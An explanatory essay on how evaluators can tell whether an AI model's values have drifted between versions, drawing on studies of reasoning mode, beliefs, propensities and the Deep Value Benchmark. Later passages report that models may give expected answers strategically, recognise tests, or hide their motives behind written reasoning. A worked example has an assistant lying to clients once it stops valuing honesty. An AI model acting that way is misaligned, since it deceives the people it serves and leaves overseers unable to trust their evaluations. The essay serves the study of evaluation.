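The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. In five sets of fine-tuned models, those trained to believe themselves incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than those trained to believe themselves capable, by 7 to 16 points. The gap didn't come from a difference in knowledge, because both versions got about equally many questions right when the researchers removed the "I don't know" option. Even on questions where both versions knew the answer, the "incapable" one was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say "I don't know". Models in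 every condition refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

An assistant that came to doubt itself in this way might stop trusting its own judgement of falls and report every one to the daughter. It would look less discreet, even though it valued discretion as much as before.

The study doesn't quite establish that behaviour changed while values stayed the same, because Wu and colleagues didn't measure values. Models trained to believe they were worthless also stated needs of their own less often, and one could describe that as a change in what they favour. The word "belief" may be too strong as well. When the researchers subtracted how much a model favoured each reply under a neutral prompt, the shift in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Some of the effect may therefore be a preference for certain sentences regardless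 of the situation. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that fits the theory's predictions.

### Longer deliberation

A model can also reach a different verdict because it thinks for longer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning switched off (or, for Gemini, set to its minimum) and then with a light reasoning setting. The weights were the same in both conditions. Each model gave a yes-or-no judgement and named the ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties). Madur asked each question three times in each setting and compared the majority answers:

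| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

If a tester ran the baseline in one setting and the retest in the other, verdicts could change in up to 9% of scenarios with no change to the weights. Claude's 1% is weak evidence about deliberation, because 33 tokens is only a sentence or two.

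Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But the stated framework also varied more across three identical requests, changing on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0 to 7 for the verdict. Some of the changes in the table would probably have appeared between two batches in the same setting, but Madur didn't run that comparison.

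The same caution applies to Madur's finding that reasoning brought the models closer together on 21 disputed scenarios, where the number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, and cases chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it when a noisy measurement is repeated. On the 79 scenarios where the models had all agreed, they disagreed slightly more in the second measurement, as one would expect from the same effect.

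Deliberation may affect answers partly by changing beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about uncertain questions, such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. If the client's assistant likewise reasons its way to a higher estimate of the risk on some runs than on others, its verdicts will differ too, even though its weights on privacy and safety stay the same.

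### New skills and new options

A more capable system may choose differently because it can do something it couldn't do before. Suppose that on day 180 the assistant estimates the risk at 22%, and an update has also taught it to book a visit from a falls nurse, who doesn't report to the family. The visit costs only 0.5 in privacy and cuts the risk by two fifths. With the same weights as before, the options compare as follows:

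| Option | Privacy lost | Expected harm from a fall | Total loss | Chosen without the nurse | Chosen with the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 0 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 45% | 17% |
| Tell the daughter | 2 | 2.20 | 4.20 | 55% | 21% |
| Book the nurse | 0.5 | 2.64 | 3.14 | not available | 61% |

A tester who counts how often the assistant tells the daughter would see a fall from 55% to 21% and conclude that it had become more discreet. One who counts how often it tells nobody would see a fall from 45% to 17% and conclude that it had become less discreet. Both would be wrong, because the weights haven't changed.

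One check is to count only the answers that pick one of the two old options. Among those, the assistant still tells nobody 45% of the time. This check is exact only under the choice rule assumed here. In practice, a new option may take more answers from one old option than from the other, especially if it closely resembles one of them.

### Checking comprehension and supplying the facts

To find out whether the new version answers differently only because it understands the probe better, the tester can use a separate conversation to ask both versions about facts in the probe, such as who is asking, what medicine the client takes and what happened. If both answer equally well, better reading becomes a less likely explanation. But a direct question about medicine points to the relevant line, so a model may find it then and still overlook it when deciding whether to keep the secret.

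A system can also understand a case but fail to express a judgement about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* compares old and new versions of models that score machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2, which replaced 3.1, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and when it listed defects without scoring, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones at least as well as 3.1. Rewording the prompt restored some variation in the scores. The new model had failed to turn its assessments into suitable scores, but someone who looked only at the scores might have thought it had no standards.

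Equalising information goes further than checking comprehension, because it gives both versions the facts they would otherwise have to know or infer. The researchers did this with successive versions of Qwen and Gemma. For each proposal, a model from a third company wrote a packet of facts for both the old and new judges. If the new judge differed only because it knew more, the gap between their scores should have closed. It changed by only 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that included zero. Packets of irrelevant facts in the same format had similar effects, so the researchers attribute this small change to the format.

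These judges were scoring proposals, not deciding whom to betray, but the design suits value probes well. In the running example, the tester can state the risk in the prompt, for instance by quoting a doctor's estimate, and try more than one figure. The same formula gives these rates of keeping the secret:

| Stated risk | Only the estimate had changed | The weight on safety rose to 38 | The weight on privacy fell to 0.95 |
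|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 52% | 49% |
| 30% | 27% | 2% | 11% |

If only the estimate changed, the new version should match the old one at both figures, because the doctor's number replaces its own estimate. If the weights changed, the two versions still differ, and the pattern of differences suggests which weight changed.

This remedy is limited because two versions given the same facts may still hold different beliefs. The new version may distrust the doctor, or it may now think the daughter is less able to help and so expect telling her to reduce the risk less. The tester can also state how much telling her would reduce the risk, but no prompt can cover every relevant belief, and the more it covers, the less it resembles anything a client would write.

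### Measuring ability and inclination together

Another approach is to build ability and inclination into one statistical model. In standard models of test scores, more ability always raises the probability of success. This probability is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the person's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

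Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that this doesn't suit propensities, because both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. A reckless investor and one too frightened to invest at all both lose out. They therefore give each task an "ideal band" of propensity, from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

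Here $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity and $r$ is half the width of the band. The denominator makes success certain in the middle of the band, and the adjustment to $a$ keeps the probability near 50% at the band's edges. If any level of discretion from −1 to 3 is acceptable in a situation and $a = 1$, an assistant at 1 always succeeds, one at −1 succeeds 54% of the time, and one at −2 succeeds only 17% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no level is too high, the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

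The researchers measured four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, using multiple-choice questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect inclination more than inability. They then used system prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. In most cases the measured propensity followed the push closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more.

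They also tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will get right. Some prediction programs used only the abilities each task demands, and others also used its propensity demands. The score was the probability that a program rates a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On types of task the programs hadn't seen, adding propensity demands raised the score by 0.019 on average, and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. On familiar types of task the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

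Easy questions help a test of drift distinguish changed values from changed ability. If the verdict on a complicated probe has changed but the discretion measured on easy questions has not, ability is the more likely explanation. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had too much of the propensity or too little, so the tester needs questions with bands in different places. Ability can also still affect the results. When a prompt pushed Llama 3.2 towards answering beyond its knowledge, the model stayed cautious, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was unable to follow the prompt or resisted it.

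*CapTrack* (2026), which measures what models lose in further training, reports shifts in default behaviour separately from losses of competence. It treats shorter, more uniform answers after instruction training as a shift in default behaviour and leaves the user to decide whether the shift is welcome.

### Whether the probes still measure the same thing

Psychologists have a related problem when they compare questionnaire scores between countries or years. Suppose that a question about privacy asks whether someone would keep a friend's illness from her family. In a place where families usually make medical decisions together, a "no" may reflect that custom and not a lower regard for privacy. Psychologists therefore test for *measurement invariance*, which means that a question relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups. A simple version of the model is

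$$x_{jt} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_t + e_{jt}$$

where $x_{jt}$ is the score on question $j$ at date $t$, $\eta_t$ is the trait, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the question reflects it, $\tau_j$ is the question's baseline and $e_{jt}$ is noise. Comparing averages is fair only if both $\lambda_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the same at the two dates.

If the assistant has really become less discreet, the model predicts a drop on every discretion probe, in proportion to $\lambda_j$. Let $x$ be the log-odds of keeping the secret. On the probe about the fall, the probability of keeping it dropped from 70% to 45%, which lowers $x$ by about 1.05. If probes about money and letters are as strongly tied to discretion, $x$ should drop by about 1.05 on them too. If it stays the same on those probes, something particular to falls has changed, such as how dangerous the assistant thinks they are.

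A changed belief can look like a changed value on this test, because one belief can affect all the probes at once. If an update taught the assistant that relatives usually act in a client's interest, it might share more on every probe, just as it would if it had become less discreet. Estimating $\lambda_j$ also takes many respondents, so a tester would have to use many versions of the assistant, or copies with different prompts, and hope that the relationships estimated from them hold for the assistant itself.

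*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* models its scoring judges in a similar way. A judge takes a weighted sum of its assessments of a proposal's soundness, novelty and other qualities, adds an offset and converts the result to a score. Changing the offset raises or lowers all scores without reordering the proposals, while changing the weights can reorder them. Qwen's newer version was mostly just more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between Gemma's versions had opposite signs for better and worse proposals, which a change in offset alone cannot produce.

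New weights on criteria are the closest thing in that study to a change in values, but the model assumes that both versions make the same assessments. If the new judge noticed different flaws, the order would change even with the old weights. The researchers accept that they can't tell from their data which weights changed. The fact packets only partly remove the doubt, since two judges can read the same facts and still assess the proposal differently.

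### Whether beliefs can explain anything

A sceptic may object that this argument excuses too much, because whatever the assistant does on day 180, someone can invent a belief that makes it consistent with the old values. If it tells the daughter, they can say it thinks the risk has risen. If it also tells the neighbours, they can say it thinks the neighbours will help. A theory that fits any behaviour is no use to a tester, and a developer with an embarrassing test result would have every reason to argue this way.

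The objection is sound if beliefs are free. Smolin and Wilder meet it in mathematical form, since a single hidden number can encode any behaviour at all if the rule that links the number to behaviour is flexible enough. Their answer is to restrict the rule. They assume that a model holds one degree of belief $z$ about each uncertain question and that the probability of taking an action follows

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1 - P(\text{act})} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

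One number per case must account for all the model's answers about that case. A stronger belief must always make the action more likely. The equation also defines a *threshold*, the level of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not. In the running example, it is a 20% risk of another fall. A new belief changes $z$ but not the threshold, which moves when the weights change.

They tried this on nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 answers, some probabilities and some decisions. They then inferred the belief from some answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

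The predictions from capable models also held up when the researchers fitted the rule in two areas and tested it in the third, or fitted it to two ways of describing a decision and tested it on another. This is the hardest constraint to satisfy with an invented belief, because the belief has to work on cases that weren't used to invent it. Weaker models did much worse, and their thresholds depended on the wording. For example, they often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. In such a model, a change of wording could look like a change in values. The study covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and it didn't compare a model with a later version of itself.

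Philosophers give a further reason why beliefs can't be assigned freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. A belief should therefore respond to evidence, which a tester can supply.

A developer who says that the assistant's estimate of the risk has risen should therefore expect several things. When asked for the probability of another fall, the assistant should give a higher figure than it did on day 0. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the answer to one such question had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The assistant should also recommend a walking frame more often, including for clients whose relatives never ask about them. If the prompt adds that she tripped over the cat and that a physiotherapist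 found her balance normal, the assistant should keep the secret about as often as it did before.

If the assistant still tells the daughter, the developer can suppose that it distrusts physiotherapists. But then it should ignore their advice about exercises too, which the tester can also check.

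## Unchanged behaviour with changed values

The test can also miss a change in values, because different values can produce the same answers. Suppose the assistant keeps the client's secret 70% of the time on both day 0 and day 180, and matches its baseline on every other probe too. Its values may still have changed, even if the tester collected plenty of answers and made no mistakes.

### Two reasons for the same answer

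An assistant may keep a client's secret out of respect for the client's wishes or to avoid complaints. If the client would complain about a broken confidence, both motives favour silence. The answer is then *overdetermined*, meaning that it has more than one reason behind it and can stay the same when one is lost.

In the previous section, the assistant gave a weight of 2 to the client's privacy, against a gain of 1.15 in safety from telling the daughter. Suppose that on day 0 the whole weight comes from respect, and that by day 180 it comes entirely from a wish to avoid complaints. The same choice rule gives these rates of keeping the secret:

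| Who would complain | Day 0: respect 2, complaints 0 | Day 90: respect 1, complaints 1 | Day 180: respect 0, complaints 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client, if the assistant told | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Nobody | 70% | 46% | 24% |
| The daughter, if the assistant kept quiet | 70% | 24% | 4% |

A probe of the first kind measures only the sum of the two weights, so it misses the change completely.

Refusals are a real example of the same ambiguity. Most language models refuse certain kinds of request, but according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), they vary widely in whether they reason carefully about the request or have simply learned to react to a trigger. An update could replace the reasoning with the reaction and leave the refusals on a familiar set of harmful requests unchanged.

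### Values that something else holds back

A changed value may also have no visible effect because an incentive outweighs it. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant never to discuss a client's health with relatives, and this instruction adds 6 to the advantage of keeping the secret. If the weight on privacy then falls from 2 to 0.95, the assistant keeps the secret 99.9% of the time before the change and 99.7% after it. A tester would need about 8,300 answers on each date to detect the difference with 80% power. Without the instruction, the rates would be 70% before the change and 45% after it, and the tester would need fewer than 70 answers on each date. If the operator later deletes the instruction, the change will first show up when the assistant tells relatives about clients' health.

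Lack of ability can also hide a change in values. An update might lead the assistant to put safety first for any client who takes blood thinners, but its verdicts won't change if it keeps missing the line about blood thinners in the medical note. If a later update improves only its reading, its verdicts may change then, and its values will seem to have changed months later than they did.

A system may also give the expected answers strategically, because of the consequences it expects if it gives others. Smith and colleagues report early signs that current models can do this.

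### Two utility functions and a new option

The falls nurse from the previous section can show how two sets of values agree until a new option appears. Telling nobody costs 2.30 in expected harm, and telling the daughter costs 3.15 in privacy and harm together. Now suppose the assistant also cares about honesty on day 0, and that by day 180 it doesn't. Write $L(a)$ for the loss of privacy and safety from an action $a$, and let $d(a)$ be 1 if the action involves a lie and 0 otherwise. The two utility functions are

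$$u_0(a) = -L(a) - 4\,d(a), \qquad u_{180}(a) = -L(a)$$

Neither option here, telling the daughter or telling nobody, involves a lie, so the two functions give both options the same value. The tester measures 70% on both dates, no matter how many answers they collect.

Then the operator lets the assistant book the nurse, who will visit only if the client has agreed. The client hasn't, so the assistant would have to lie to make the booking:

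| Option | Loss on day 0 | Loss on day 180 | Chosen on day 0 | Chosen on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 2.30 | 2.30 | 69% | 34% |
| Tell the daughter | 3.15 | 3.15 | 29% | 14% |
| Book the nurse by lying | 5.88 | 1.88 | 2% | 52% |

Even before the booking service existed, the tester could have found the change with a probe about another lie, such as one told to a landlord. A probe set can detect a change in how much a system weighs a consideration only if the options in at least one probe differ on that consideration.

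This can be stated exactly if choices depend on a weighted sum. Let $f_j(x)$ be how much better one option on probe $x$ does than the other on consideration $j$, and let $\Delta w_j$ be the change in that consideration's weight. The change has no effect on any answer if

$$\sum_j \Delta w_j\, f_j(x_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every probe } x_i$$

The loss of honesty satisfies this because $f_j$ is zero on all the old probes, and the swap of respect for fear of complaints satisfies it because $-2 + 2 = 0$. With $k$ separate considerations, a tester needs at least $k$ two-way probes to rule out every change in the weights that leaves the answers the same. The stress test of model specifications started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed. If only a tenth of those were separate considerations, 100 probes would leave at least 230 independent ways to change the weights without changing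 any answer.

A change in values can leave every answer the same because updates aren't random. An update that moved all the weights at random would almost certainly change some answers. But if clients reward the assistant for keeping their secrets, the rewards maintain the combined strength of the two motives without fixing how much each contributes.

### A value that leaves no trace

All these changes would show in some situation. It is harder to say whether a value could change without showing in any. Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) describes a similar case with pain. It imagines super-spartans, who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it, and super-super-spartans, who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. They may still think privately that the pain is intolerable. Putnam argued that if this story contains no hidden contradiction, then the fact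 that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even how they would normally behave. The counterpart would be an assistant that has come to favour telling families everything, but never does so, never recommends it and denies the preference when asked.

Stout replies in *Behaviourism* that the warriors have a reason to hide their pain and would show it without that reason, which is all a behaviourist needs. Putnam's own story supports him, since one warrior in it gives up the code and begins to show pain normally. Stout compares such cases to a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane, which is still soluble. If a warrior would show no pain in *any* circumstances, Stout doubts that the pain is real. We call a pain unbearable when someone can't bear it stoically, which is a fact about how they would behave.

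According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most behaviourists have claimed only that a state of mind must affect a person's dispositions in some way that others could discover, which is a weaker claim than their critics suppose. On this view, two people's states of mind cannot differ unless the difference could show in some possible situation.

By contrast, *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet process information so differently that only one of them is intelligent. Stout also discusses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, creatures who have beliefs and desires but have become incapable of any behaviour, and admits that they are a major challenge.

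Even so, the behaviourist's reply seems stronger for values than for pain. Putnam's story is convincing largely because we know how pain feels and can imagine someone feeling it without showing it. But if the assistant would not favour openness in any situation, it is hard to say in what sense it still values openness.

The reply also depends on what counts as a possible situation. The course notes for MIT's *24.09 Minds and Machines* give the example of someone whose fingers would twitch if an instrument touched a certain part of the brain, and conclude that a behaviourist surely doesn't mean to count that disposition. Deciding which dispositions to count is harder for AI systems, because companies routinely retrain them. Two versions might answer alike in every conversation and still respond differently to the same further training.

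An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, which also appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, suggests how a model's values could change while its behaviour stays the same. Researchers trained one model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another on documents that explained it by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences, and the two models generalised to different values. The models may already have differed in conversation before the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that a difference in values can be absent from all behaviour. It does suggest a further test for a developer who has snapshots of the old and new versions, who could give copies of each the same small amount of training and compare the results.

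### The Deep Value Benchmark

The cheese models show that the same examples can teach different values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured which of two possible lessons models draw from examples. It tested what models infer about a user's values rather than the models' own values, but the design would work for those too.

They give the example of someone who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A healthcare assistant that understood the reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned only the coincidental pattern would recommend family doctors, even those who explain little.

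The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It uses 11 deep values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, drawn from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's theory of basic values. It pairs them with 20 shallow preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address, which crowdworkers had rated for shallowness, neutrality and breadth. A model reads 4, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI tools. If the user's deep value is $v_1$ and their shallow preference is $s_1$, every choice takes the form

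$$(v_1, s_1) \succ (v_2, s_2)$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". Either the value or the style could explain every choice. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose $(v_1, s_2)$ or $(v_2, s_1)$. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value. A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the style would score 0, and guessing would give 0.5.

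The researchers built 400 combinations of values, styles and contexts, and 12,000 test questions. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers, and the overall rate was 0.30. Every model scored significantly below 0.5, so all of them leaned towards the style. The researchers also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample of 1,302 questions. One asked for a 50-word rationale before the answer, and the other told the model to go by the user's underlying values:

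| Model | Rationale first | Standard prompt | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
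| All nine | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

More examples made almost no difference. The rate was 0.31 with 4 choices and 0.30 with both 20 and 40. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The value itself mattered more, with a rate of 0.51 when the user favoured tradition and 0.42 when the user favoured universalism. Models tended to pick up values that they rated as unpopular or distinctive.

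When the researchers told models which value a user held, the models picked the option that expressed it 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer the value from the user's choices. They may be right, but this easier task also left out the user's taste in style, so the models had no competing cue.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a low score isn't exactly an error. The researchers call the perfect overlap a "worst-case" scenario and accept that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable. None of their three studies with people included the main task, so nobody knows whether people would do better. The researchers suggest that differences between models or over time may be more useful than the raw rates, and someone testing for drift would compare the rates in this way.

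The benchmark suggests that probes of an assistant's own values can miss a change if they repeat a coincidence in the training examples. Suppose every client who asks for secrecy in a company's fine-tuning examples is polite. The new version may have learned to keep secrets or to please polite people. Probes written in the same style can't distinguish the two. That takes cases such as a rude client asking for secrecy, or a client's daughter politely asking about the secret.

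### What the remedies leave open

The most direct way to separate motives is to vary one incentive and hold everything else fixed. In the complaints example, the tester changes only who would complain. Smith and colleagues recommend the same approach for telling a calculated action from a habit. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

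It is hard to change only the incentive. If the prompt says that the client never complains, the assistant may infer that she cares little about her privacy, and then even a respectful assistant might tell the daughter more often. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt telling Gemini it was Qwen, a different model, seemed to change what it believed about itself. Gemini was hard to talk out of this, but with more theatrical prompts it dropped the role as soon as someone asked. Changing the incentive can therefore also change a belief, or it can have no effect because the model treats the story as fiction or recognises a test.

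To separate values that usually go together, as the benchmark does, someone must first think of the rival explanation. The number of combinations grows quickly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues sampled 400 because the full set was too large. The separated cases can also be strange. Honesty and kindness rarely conflict in a taxi booking, so we may learn little about the assistant's daily work from a test that makes them conflict there.

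A tester can also ask the assistant for its reasons. If it explained on day 0 that the client has a right to decide who knows, but explains on day 180 that the client might complain, the tester has good reason to investigate even though the verdicts match. Unchanged reasons are much weaker evidence that the values are unchanged, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. Smith and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on written reasoning alone will count every unstated motive as absent.

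Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In the Deep Value Benchmark, asking for a rationale lowered the rate from 0.30 to 0.25, and the rationales often mentioned the surface features. The tester should therefore first collect verdicts without reasons, then ask for reasons in separate copies of the conversation, using the same wording on both dates.

Evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on what the model writes. Putnam used this idea to answer the objection that nobody could ever test whether super-super-spartans feel pain. He imagined that scientists discover brain waves that a simple scheme decodes into English, and confirm on ordinary people that the decoded text matches their thoughts. If the scheme also produced coherent English from the warriors' brains, it would be reasonable to believe the decoded text. He added that this evidence could still be misleading, because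 a second kind of wave might decode into a message about having fooled everyone with the first.

To check this way of reading an assistant's motives, a developer would first need cases where the motive is known. Smith and colleagues argue that such cases are missing for deception, because labelling them means answering questions about a model's beliefs and goals that may have no definite answer in current systems. Fine-tuning a model to have a particular motive doesn't solve this, since someone still has to establish that the training produced that motive and not a reflex. The same problem arises in telling respect from fear of complaints. A method checked on the old version may also fail on the new one if the update changed how the model represents its motives.

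The developer can at least test the internal reading against behaviour. If fear of complaints has replaced respect, as the reading indicates, the assistant should keep the secret much less often when the daughter is the one who would complain. If the assistant still keeps it 70% of the time, either the reading is wrong or the assistant doesn't expect the daughter to complain. The developer can check the second possibility by asking the assistant.
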